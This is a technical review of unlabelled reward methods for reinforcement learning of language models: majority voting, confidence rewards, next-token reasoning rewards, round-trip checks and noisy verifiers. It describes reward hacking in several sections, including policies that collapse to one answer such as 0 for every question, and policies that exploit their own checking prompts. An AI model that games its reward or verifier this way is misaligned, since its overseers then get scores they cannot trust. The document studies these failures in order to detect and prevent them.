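Voting works well when answers are short and easy to extract, many different wrong answers are possible, and the policy is already right fairly often. It suits mathematics well, but multiple choice less so because wrong answers are spread over fewer options. If all 16 rollouts miss a four-option question, at least six must choose the same wrong option and be rewarded for it, so at most ten rewards are right. This may be one reason TTRL's gains on GPQA-Diamond were small, ranging from −1.4 to +4.9 points across six models, although the questions also require scientific knowledge that voting cannot supply.

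A reliable vote takes many rollouts. Suppose the policy gives the correct answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and its other answers are too scattered to win. The wrong answer beats the correct one in about 29% of votes with eight rollouts and 15% with 64. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a vote's reliability as varying from prompt to prompt.

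TTRL samples 64 rollouts to vote on an answer, twice as many as it trains on. Wilson and colleagues avoided the extra sampling by voting within the same 16 rollouts that they used for training. EMPO increased training time by about 18% for the 7B model on general questions because it used a second model to compare answers. Confidence rewards need neither extra rollouts nor a second model.

He and colleagues note that many general tasks have no suitable criterion for voting. Eight essays on the same topic will all differ. If EMPO put each one in its own cluster, every reward would be 1/8 and the policy would learn nothing from GRPO. A trainer could group the essays by their main claim, but voting would reward the most common opinion regardless of how well each essay argued for it. With medical advice, the policy might tell a patient to rest in most rollouts but point out a symptom that needs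 urgent care in the best one. Voting would train it to stop mentioning the symptom.

A confidence reward can score an essay, but the score is useful only if confidence tracks quality. In mathematics, a mistake may lower the policy's confidence in the steps that follow. The most predictable sentence in an essay, however, is often a cliché, and an original one may score badly because the policy assigned it a low probability.

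## Why agreement and confidence rewards collapse, and what prevents it

Agreement and confidence rewards tend to improve a policy for a few hundred steps and then make it much worse. He et al. attribute the early gains to sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on what the policy already preferred. Their proof for majority voting explains why the gains run out, but only partly explains why accuracy then falls, because it treats each problem separately.

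### How voting sharpens one problem

The proof starts from a standard objective, which rewards the policy $\pi$ but penalises it for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one rollout to another cannot improve the objective, so $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ must be the same for every rollout $y$. Rearranging gives

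$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0. The optimum therefore multiplies the probability of every rollout with the most common answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, then rescales. If that answer had a share $p$ of the probability, its new share is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

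This is the same as multiplying the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$. Now make the new policy the reference, vote again and repeat. With $\beta = 1$ and a starting share of 40%, the result is:

| Round | Odds of the majority answer | Its share |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.67 | 40% |
| 1 | 1.81 | 64% |
| 2 | 4.93 | 83% |
| 3 | 13.39 | 93% |

Nothing in this calculation depends on whether the answer is right. A common misconception would go from 40% to 93% just as quickly.

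The calculation depends on updating the reference. If the original model stayed the reference, the optimum with $\beta = 1$ would remain at 64% however long training lasted. But researchers often use a much weaker penalty. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, set $\beta$ to 0.001. This multiplies the odds by $e^{1000}$, so even a fixed reference barely restrains the policy.

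### When the assumptions hold

He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share converges to 1 under two assumptions:

- **Majority stability:** the most common answer never changes.
- **Effective learning:** every update raises that answer's share.

A share could keep rising and still level off at 70%, so the proof assumes that each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum.

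To check the assumptions, the researchers trained on four problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts for each vote. Each problem's majority answer stayed the same, and its share of the votes rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% in 50 steps. This is good evidence for the theorem in the setting it describes. Ordinary training uses far fewer rollouts, so the majority answer can change by chance, and it trains one set of parameters on thousands of problems.

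Because problems share the policy's parameters, training on one can change the majority answer to another. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a policy, one problem at a time, on six problems where its most confident rollout was usually wrong. Two problems outside the training set still went from wrong to right. TTRL also corrected many majority answers on MATH-500, which could not happen under majority stability.

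If the theorem's assumptions held for every problem, voting would not cause a collapse. The model would settle on its initial majority answer to each problem, and accuracy would level off at that of the original model's votes, which is usually higher than the accuracy of a single answer. A fall below the starting point must therefore come from how training on some problems affects others. In one extreme test, He and colleagues made 1,024 updates using a single set of votes on 1,024 problems. Agreement reached 100%, while accuracy on three held-out contests fell to zero.

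### Five rewards and three kinds of failure

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition problems. At first, training on votes matched or beat training on true answers on three contest benchmarks. Then accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these runs, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

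The researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts. Performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even when they combined the most stable choices, the policy collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

They also compared five rewards, tuning each one separately:

| Reward | How the policy failed |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accuracy declined gradually |
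| Self-certainty | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Sequence probability | Answers became very short |
| Negative token entropy | Text became repetitive |
| Average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Text became repetitive |

Rewarding a product of token probabilities should lead to very short answers. Averaging over tokens removes that incentive but rewards repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Suppose a rollout has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5. Adding 400 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 lowers the average to about 0.11, so the policy appears far more confident even though its reasoning hasn't improved. Voting avoids both problems because it depends only on the final answer.

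The researchers then trained on 25 MATH-500 problems one at a time, using average log-probability as the reward. For 22 of them, training only made the policy more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. On the other three, the policy's answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. Training corrected the answer when the policy's most confident rollout was usually right, even though the answer it initially preferred was wrong.

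### The same answer to every question

Shafayat and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), which also rewards the majority answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on held-out contests. On two of the sets, SRT's best accuracy matched that of training on true answers. On the third, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, then fell. The reward jumped just as accuracy dropped. After that, the policy wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

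In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, using majority voting as the reward. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was answering 0 to every question. In one rollout, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 g of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Because all the rollouts agreed, each earned the full reward. Across their experiments, majority voting worked only for Qwen models specialised in mathematics, and training with self-certainty as the reward collapsed in every setting.

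Wrong labels alone don't explain these failures. Rahman and colleagues also replaced up to 70% of the true answers with the model's most common wrong answers, and Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which such labels lowered performance by 9.8 points when all of them were wrong, but even that drop is not a collapse to a single answer. The important difference is probably that those labels stayed fixed, whereas with voting the policy can earn more reward by changing the label.

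The sharpening theorem doesn't predict that a policy will answer 0 to everything, since it has each problem settle on its own initial favourite. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on shared parameters. Take $N$ problems with the same two possible answers, A and B, and let $z_i$ be the log-odds of A on problem $i$. Ding splits it into a part specific to the problem and a part that all problems share:

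$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Here $v$ stands for anything in the network that moves all answers the same way, such as a preference for a particular number, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it affects each problem. Training with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the log-odds at the rate

$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F \rangle$$

where $F$ is the average push that voting gives a problem and $\langle F \rangle$ is its mean over all problems. The term containing $1/N$ is ordinary sharpening, which slows down as the dataset grows because each problem appears in fewer updates. The shared term doesn't slow down, because every problem contributes to it.

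With three rollouts per vote and a probability $p$ of answering A, the push is $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$. If half the problems favour A and half favour B equally strongly, their pushes on $v$ cancel. If random sampling then tilts every problem slightly towards A, the effect depends on how likely the favoured answers already are. Below 79%, the tilt strengthens the push from problems that favour A and weakens the push from those that favour B, so the tilt grows. Above 79%, a problem's push weakens as its favoured answer becomes more likely, so the tilt shrinks.

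The outcome depends on whether the problems become confident before the tilt is large enough to flip those that favour B. A larger dataset gives the tilt more time. Ding estimates the critical number of problems as

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

where $\delta$ is the initial tilt, $F(a)$ is the push at the problems' initial confidence and $F^*$ is the push at 79%. In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and favourites starting at 62%, the critical number was about 536. Doubling $\lambda$ would cut it to roughly a quarter.

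Ding tested the mechanism on a small Transformer that compared the sum of three digits with the sum of three others. A version whose output could not shift the same way on every input never collapsed, and adding a shared bias brought the collapse back. This is strong evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse. The theory is less useful for predicting when collapse will happen. Its best predictions, made from the network before reinforcement learning, were right in 71% of cases and mostly underestimated the risk. Nobody has measured $\lambda$ for a large language model.

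### Small datasets and test-time training

Ding built the theory to explain a result from He and colleagues, who trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. The smallest set didn't lead to reward hacking even though the policy saw each problem 600 times, compared with about once for the largest set.

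This makes test-time training a relatively safe use of voting, since the test set is usually small. Training on the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC, another American mathematics contest, improved accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024 without a collapse. Accuracy on both contests rose even after training on 32 other problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong.

He et al. suggest that training on a small dataset changes the policy only locally. With 32 problems, the policy's KL divergence from the original model reached 0.057, about half the value with 512. But the safe size varies by model. In experiments by Rahman et al., Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B remained stable when trained with voting on 1,024 mathematics problems. A small dataset also gives the policy less to learn from, and this remedy doesn't help a trainer who wants to use a large collection of unlabelled questions.

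### Rewarding rare answers

Another approach is to reward exploration, so that the policy keeps producing different answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, model one problem at a time and find three regimes. If the incentive to explore is too weak, only collapsed policies are stable. If it is strong enough, only policies that spread their probability over several answers are stable. At strengths between these two regimes, the outcome depends on the starting policy. With ten possible answers, a reward for agreement, and an exploration incentive that pulls the policy towards equal probabilities, the boundaries are at strengths of 0.10 and 0.28.

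For majority voting, they analyse a bonus of $-c\log q$, where $q$ is the share of the group that gave the same answer. Suppose seven of eight rollouts agree. Each of the seven gets $1 + c\log(8/7)$, and the remaining one gets $c\log 8$. The rare answer earns more if

$$c\log 8 - c\log\tfrac{8}{7} = c\log 7 > 1$$

so $c$ must be above 0.514. This applies if the trainer adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the trainer adds it afterwards, the division has already stretched the voting reward's gap from 1 to 3.02, so reversing a near-total collapse takes a coefficient of 1.55. Preventing a collapse takes slightly less, about 1.38.

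The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that half of the initial majority answers were wrong. After 200 steps without a bonus, the policy gave almost the same answer every time on 66% to 79% of the problems that had started with some disagreement. A bonus with $c = 0.6$ cut this to at most 1.9% when they added it before the division. The same bonus added afterwards made little difference. The bonus that worked had mixed effects on accuracy:

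| Measure | Before training | Voting | Voting with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer is right | 0.354 | 0.481 | 0.365 |
| At least one of 32 answers is right | – | 0.561 | 0.710 |
| A separate reward model picks a right answer from 32 | 0.603 | 0.526 | 0.569 |

The bonus kept more right answers among the samples but lost most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. When a reward model chose among 32 answers, the original policy did best. Voting can therefore do damage that doesn't show up in average accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which voting lost 21.6% of problems and gained 0.7%, while average accuracy held steady or rose.

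In Hwang and Hwang's model, a bonus that treats all answers alike can't correct a wrong majority, because it preserves the ranking of the answers. The model leaves out the effects of shared parameters. Ding tried a bonus for balancing the two answers across problems. The small Transformer stopped giving the same answer to every problem, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task.

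### Rephrased questions, more votes and early stopping

Co-rewarding gives the policy two wordings of the same question and rewards answers that agree with the majority across both, so a shortcut that depends on one wording earns less. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *JURY-RL* that this usually delays reward hacking rather than preventing it, because shortcuts can spread to every wording. For example, a policy that answers 0 to every question gives the same answer to both wordings, so it is still rewarded.

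Taking more votes doesn't help when the policy prefers a wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* derives a bound for questions with two possible answers. If the policy gives its preferred answer with probability at least $1/2 + \gamma$ on every question, the error rate of a majority vote over $m$ samples differs from the share of questions on which the policy prefers the wrong answer by at most $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$. As $m$ grows, the error rate therefore approaches that share rather than zero. He et al. found that using 32 rollouts instead of 8 made policies collapse in fewer steps.

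Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Shafayat and colleagues recommend tracking accuracy on a small labelled set and keeping the best checkpoint. The labelled set is needed because the training reward keeps rising through the collapse. Keeping the best checkpoint preserves the early gains, though on DAPO those gains fell well short of the gains from training with true answers.

### Checking a few of the votes

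An outside check can reject an answer that every rollout agrees on. JURY-RL takes a vote over the rollouts' answers as usual, and a Lean pipeline then tries to prove that the winning answer is correct. If the proof succeeds, every rollout with that answer gets a reward of 1. Only one answer per group needs checking, which limits the computation required.

If Lean finds no proof, JURY-RL penalises the majority answer and gives higher rewards to the others, especially the more popular ones. Suppose eight rollouts split 4, 2, 1 and 1 between four answers. With the penalty strength set to 1, the formula gives −0.25 to each rollout with the majority answer, +0.33 to each of the two with the second most popular answer and +0.17 to each of the remaining two. These rewards add up to zero but differ, so GRPO can learn from the group.

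Lean may fail to prove a correct answer because the translation into formal language failed or the search was too hard. The update then makes that answer less likely. The check can also accept wrong answers, since a proof covers only the formal statement. Gupta and Joshi put its precision at 84.5%. Even so, one policy trained with this check averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on true answers, and the results for two other models were similarly close.

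A trainer can also buy true labels for some of the problems. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines these with majority votes on the rest. Its method, CARE, decides which labels would be most useful before buying them. Gupta and Joshi report that labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when chosen this way, but not when chosen at random. For a dataset the size of DAPO-17k, that would still mean paying for about 3,500 labels.

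Even a poor check can be useful if it only adjusts the weight of votes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong majority reinforces itself. Its method gives extra weight to votes for answers that a tool-based check supports. Gupta and Joshi report that the check's precision was 25% to 39%, yet weighted voting beat ordinary voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding answers that failed the check made results worse. This makes sense because a noisy check can shift a close vote toward the right answer, but using it to discard answers will remove many correct ones.

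### Using collapse to compare models

He and colleagues used the collapse to estimate how much a model is likely to gain from reinforcement learning. Their Model Collapse Step is the step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards are correct. This can happen once the policy gives the same wrong answer in every rollout, because every rollout then gets a reward of 1 when it should get 0.

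In the test, seven OLMo, Llama and Qwen models collapsed after between 14 and 195 steps. Models that lasted longer gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary training with true answers. The tests used 1.19 billion tokens in total, and the ordinary training of all seven models took 5.6 times as many. The Model Collapse Step predicted the gains better than the improvement from sampling 256 answers instead of one did.

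The correlation is encouraging, but three of the models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted at least 112. Much of the correlation may come from the difference between these two groups, so it is unclear how well the test separates similar models. A trainer would also need true labels for at least a sample of the problems, because checking whether a reward is correct requires the true answer, although He and colleagues describe the test as needing no true labels.

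A model that collapses early may benefit from more training beforehand. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on worked reasoning for 43,500 mathematics problems before training it with majority voting. The model then improved on held-out problems, and improved more if they had also continued its pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training it on only the final solutions to the same problems did not work, even after the additional pretraining.

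## Rewards from unlabelled text and from checks that can only refute

Agreement and confidence rewards collapse because the policy supplies both the answers and the evidence for them. Evidence can also come from outside the policy without labels, since any text shows what its author wrote next, and some wrong answers are easy to expose even when nobody knows the right one. He and colleagues consider such rewards more promising for long training because their evidence doesn't change with the policy. But each of them measures something other than how well the policy did the task, and for some tasks the two differ greatly.

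### Reasoning before the next word

Language models usually learn from text by predicting each token directly. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (RPT; Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has the policy reason before predicting. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation, and 0 otherwise. In the paper's example, the text so far is "Electric force grows with charge" and the next word is "size". A policy that predicted "magnitude" would get a reward of 0, although the sentence would be just as true.

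A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained for 1,000 steps on 4,428 competition problems with their solutions. Training skipped tokens that a small model could easily predict. On the hardest held-out tokens, the trained model's accuracy reached 23.75%, compared with 20.43% for the original model predicting directly. The trained model also scored higher on MMLU-Pro (71.1% against 68.9%). After both models had a further round of RLVR, it scored 58.3% on 200 test questions and the original scored 52.7%, a difference of about 11 questions.

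This is a narrow test of learning from raw text. The text was mostly worked mathematics, and the policy could already reason before training, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a study led by Nvidia, give a graded reward instead. The policy writes a thought $c$ after the preceding text $x_{<t}$, and the reward is the gain in log-probability of the real next token $x_t$:

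$$r(c) = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\bar p$ is a slowly updated copy of the policy that predicts the continuation without first generating a thought. If the thought raises the probability of the true continuation from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. If a misleading thought lowers it to 0.1, the reward is about −0.69. This is similar to rewarding the probability of a reference answer, except that the target can come from any document.

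The two rewards also favour different predictions. Suppose "size" follows a phrase 60% of the time and "magnitude" 40%. A model gets the most reward under RPT by always predicting "size", and under RLP by giving the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

RLP subtracts the average reward of several thoughts about the same token from each thought's reward, so the slow copy's prediction cancels, as RLPR's baseline does. For the two thoughts above, the advantages are ±1.61 whether the starting probability was 0.2 or 0.4. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say the copy's lag helps prevent reward hacking, but under their equations it can't affect the update.

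They rewarded one randomly chosen token per document and then gave every model the same later training, which consisted of supervised examples followed by RLVR. The table shows average scores on mathematics and science tests:

| Model | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, unchanged | 30.32 | 39.34 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, more ordinary pretraining | 30.85 | 39.90 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RLP | 36.03 | 42.51 |
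| Nemotron 12B, ordinary pretraining | 42.81 | 65.31 |
| Nemotron 12B, RLP | 61.32 | 68.09 |

RLP's lead shrank in both models, from 18.5 points to 2.8 in the larger one, although the paper describes these gains as compounding. Later training would probably have taught the models much of what RLP did. Extra computation doesn't explain the remaining lead. In a separate comparison using equal computation, RLP scored 43.36 after 170 million tokens of text, while ordinary pretraining scored 38.04 after 6 billion.

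Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared RLP with RPT on the 1.7B model. With computation matched, RLP averaged 42.86 and RPT 35.68. A small base model rarely predicts a hard token exactly, so RPT may often have given every attempt in a group zero reward.

Both rewards measure how well reasoning predicts what an author wrote. When the text is a correct worked solution, predicting it well is close to reasoning well. RLP also helped when the text came from web pages, raising the average from 34.19 to 42.13, so the text need not be mathematical. But the tests still covered mathematics and science. A thought that predicts bad medical advice on one web page gets as much reward as a thought that predicts good advice on another. In fiction, the best next word may be one that reasoning could not predict.

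### Recovering the input from the output

One way to check a translation is to translate it back and compare the result with the original. *Dual Supervised Learning* (2017) calls two such tasks primal and dual because the input of each is the output of the other. It points out that translation loses almost no information in either direction, whereas labelling an image loses so much that nobody could redraw the photograph from a label such as "cat".

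Most tasks lose information in this way. *DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the input into a known part and an unknown part, and has a model recover only the unknown part from the output and the known part. Suppose three pens cost \$4 each, a bag costs \$5, and the policy gives the total as \$17. If the pen price is the unknown part, the dual question is how much each pen costs when three pens and a \$5 bag cost \$17. The answer is \$4, which matches the original price. A wrong total of \$20 would give a pen price of \$5.

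She and her colleagues report average gains of 6.4 points on four mathematics benchmarks and 2.1 points on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, across 756 translation directions. Using reconstruction to choose among finished answers raised performance by 9.3 points but required more computation.

Reconstruction measures whether the output preserved information, and a bad output can preserve it too. Translating "it's raining cats and dogs" into German word for word produces nonsense that translates back exactly. The natural German phrase, "es regnet in Strömen", might come back as "it's pouring" and score lower. The same problem occurs in mathematics when one model solves both a problem and its reverse. If the model calculates a triangle's area as base times height, it will give an area of 24 instead of 12 for a base of 6 and a height of 4. Given an area of 24 and a base of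 6, it will then calculate a height of 4, which matches the original exactly.

*Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains chemistry models this way, adds a format reward so that an invalid output can't outrank a valid one by reconstructing its input well. It sets the size of that reward from the lowest reconstruction score in some preliminary training steps. The paper says this guarantees that valid outputs always rank above invalid ones, but the guarantee fails if a later score is lower.

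For an essay, the dual task might be to recover the assignment from the essay. An essay that began by copying out the assignment would then score very well.

### Answers that are hard to find but easy to test

Finding an antiderivative can be hard, but testing one takes only a few calculations. Suppose the policy proposes $(x-1)e^x$ as the integral of $xe^x$. A program can estimate the slope of the proposal at several random points and compare it with $xe^x$. At $x = 1$, both are about 2.72. If the policy had wrongly proposed $xe^x$, the slope there would be about 5.44 and the proposal would fail. He et al. describe a system called LADDER that gets its reward from numerical checks like this, without an answer key.

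The check measures numerical agreement, which is very close to the goal. But a policy could still pass by restating the problem as "the integral of $te^t$ from 0 to $x$", so the program would also have to reject answers that contain an integral sign.

In their own experiment, He and colleagues had a language model check its own answers to Countdown puzzles, which require combining given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 8 and 25 and a target of 49, one solution is 25 + 3 × 8. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote an expression, then judged in a separate prompt whether the expression used each number once and reached the target. That verdict was the reward.

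Both models reached higher accuracy on held-out puzzles than models rewarded for the average log-probability of their tokens. The share of correct rewards fell around step 200, as the policy began to exploit its own checking, then recovered and settled above 0.5. The true success rate kept rising throughout. This is encouraging, since the confidence reward did not recover, but even after recovering, this reward was wrong nearly half the time.

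The result also depended on the wording of the checking prompt. Of the two prompts tested, the 1.7B base model learned only with the one that told it not to look for a new solution and to reject anything that wasn't a valid expression. An instruction-tuned model of the same size learned with both prompts, starting above 60% accuracy and finishing above 80%.

A verifier for Countdown only has to do arithmetic because the rules define success completely, but essays have no such rules, and good ones are hard to recognise. *Rubric Curriculum RL* still found a generation-verification gap in fiction. When a model chose the best of several of its own stories, GPT-5.2 judged the chosen story better than a single attempt more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories. But training against a fixed rubric raised the reward almost to its maximum without consistently improving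 the policy's win rate against the original model.

A gap is therefore not enough for lasting improvement. Comparing stories in pairs and adding criteria during training sustained the improvement for more than 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence that a model's fiction can improve without labels, but the standard had to change during training, which was not necessary for Countdown.

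### Learning only from refuted answers

Unit tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right, and many other checks have the same limit. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (NOPO), measured this asymmetry on answers from Qwen3-4B before training:

| Benchmark and check | Rejected answers that were wrong (%) | Accepted answers that were wrong (%) | Wrong answers rejected (%) |
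|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, public tests | 100 | 20.7 | 91.3 |
| TACO (code), public tests | 100 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic, format and allowed values | 100 | 73.0 | 34.8 |
| OlympiadBench, the model's own review | 95.8 | 46.3 | 12.5 |

The ZebraLogic check does not use the puzzle's clues. For OlympiadBench, the prompt instructed the model to reject a solution only if it found a specific error that changed the answer, and to accept it when in doubt. This kept false rejections rare, but the model accepted most wrong solutions.

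Rewarding every answer that passes such a check can reinforce mistakes. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are right and the check rejects 4 of the 12 wrong ones, roughly the rate on ZebraLogic. GRPO then gives each of the 12 remaining rollouts an advantage of +0.58, though 8 are wrong. The policy can then get more reward by making the kinds of mistake that the check misses. After GRPO training on CodeContests, a larger share of the accepted programs were wrong than before training.

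NOPO gives surviving answers no direct push. It only lowers the probability of each rejected answer $y$ to prompt $x$, using the loss

$$L = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta\Delta}\big), \qquad \Delta = \log\pi(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. The push weakens as the answer becomes less likely than it was originally. With the paper's setting of $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 24% of its initial strength once $\Delta$ reaches −20.

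Lowering the probability of some answers raises the probability of others, and the loss doesn't determine which. NOPO therefore multiplies the loss by the share of the group that the check did not reject, which is 12/16 in the example. If the check rejects every rollout, the weight is zero and the policy doesn't change, because there is no sign of anything better to move towards. Removing this weight lowered Qwen3-8B's scores on all five benchmarks by 1.2 to 4.4 points.

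Xu and colleagues trained on each benchmark's own problems using only the partial checks, then scored the policies with complete tests or true answers. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B solved 52.86% of problems within 16 attempts after NOPO, compared with 48.93% after GRPO and 46.85% before training. The results look quite different when the number of attempts varies:

| Qwen3-4B | CodeContests, 1 attempt | CodeContests, 512 attempts | LiveCodeBench, 1 attempt | LiveCodeBench, 512 attempts |
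|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.04 | 51.05 | 26.03 | 42.29 |
| GRPO | 37.23 | 48.54 | 29.40 | 41.71 |
| NOPO | 26.87 | 66.95 | 25.33 | 50.86 |

GRPO was much better at solving problems on the first attempt, so rewarding answers that pass the check can still help when the check catches most errors, as the public tests did here. NOPO widened the range of problems the policy could solve over repeated attempts, and this carried over to new problems. After training on CodeContests, the policy trained with NOPO solved an average of 29.49% of problems on three other code benchmarks within 16 attempts, compared with 23.66% before training and 23.30% with GRPO.

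A user who sees only one answer would get little of that benefit. Extra attempts help only if a check can pick out the right one, and a trainer with such a check could have used it as the reward. Long training can also make the policy's outputs increasingly random, so Xu and colleagues kept the last checkpoint before they saw this happen.

The method depends on the check catching a good share of the errors. On OlympiadBench, where the model's own review caught only 9% to 13% of wrong solutions, NOPO beat GRPO by 0.89 points with the 4B model and lost by 0.45 with the 8B one. Checks on medical advice and essays would often catch an even smaller share. A program could reject a reply that recommends more than a drug's maximum dose, or an essay with an invented quotation, but it would pass a reply that overlooked the patient's main symptom or a dull essay with accurate quotations.

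## Testing a learned verifier before training on it

Before training starts, a trainer can label some answers, count a verifier's mistakes and compare it with the alternatives. This rules out the worst verifiers but is a poor way to choose among the rest, because training on two verifiers with the same error rates can produce very different policies.

### What random errors do to the learning signal

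Suppose a verifier's errors are random, so that they depend only on whether the rollout is right and not on anything else in it. Let FPR be the share of wrong rollouts that the verifier accepts and FNR the share of right rollouts that it rejects. A right rollout then earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference between them is

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that pays no attention to correctness. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the policy learns only from this difference, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards.

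Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to the share $p$ of wrong rollouts during training. In their simplest model, with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of change. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers disappear. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. A smaller positive $J$ slows learning but doesn't change the final outcome. Experiments on Python programming with randomly flipped rewards showed the predicted switch at $J = 0$.

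The endpoint prediction assumes unlimited training and no penalty for moving away from the original policy, but real runs have a limited budget. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' own experiments, policies trained at $J = 0.3$ finished at 14.6 to 16.0, compared with 20.8 without noise.

Gupta and Joshi also report measured error rates on MATH-500 for a rule-based checker and for a language model used as a verifier. The last two columns of the table below show the average advantage of a right rollout over a wrong one, assuming random errors and large groups.

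| Verifier | FPR | FNR | $J$ | Gap if 50% of rollouts are right | Gap if 5% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 4.59 |
| Rules | 0 | 10.4% | 0.896 | 1.80 | 4.33 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 | 1.02 | 1.05 |

When the policy gets half its rollouts right, the language model provides a bit more than half the signal that the rules do. On a hard problem it provides about a quarter, because most rollouts are wrong and false positives increase the spread of the rewards, which GRPO divides by. False negatives have the same effect on problems that the policy nearly always gets right. This may be why, at the same $J$, false positives did more damage than false negatives in the programming experiments, where the policy failed most of the time.

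### Most rewards can go to wrong answers

Take 1,000 rollouts, of which 5% are right, and a verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. It rewards 40 of the 50 right answers and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so about 70% of its rewards go to wrong answers. The same verifier looks far better on easier problems:

| Share of rollouts that are right | Share of rewards that go to wrong answers |
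|---|---|
| 5% | 70% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 80% | 3% |

$J$ is 0.7 in every row. Precision measured on a benchmark where half the answers are right therefore doesn't carry over to a policy whose answers are mostly wrong.

The policy can still learn in the first row. A wrong answer earns 0.10 on average, which is below the overall average reward of 0.135, so training makes wrong answers less likely. Policies can tolerate a lot of this noise. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which lowers $J$ to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, so a positive $J$ does not guarantee that training will succeed.

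A trainer who knows the error rates can also correct for them. The corrected reward $(r - \text{FPR})/J$ averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this correction, so the published methods apply their corrections after normalising. In tests with real verifiers, one such method gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward, according to Gupta and Joshi. It failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own common mistakes, and nobody has tested this kind of correction on errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

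### Errors that the policy can trigger

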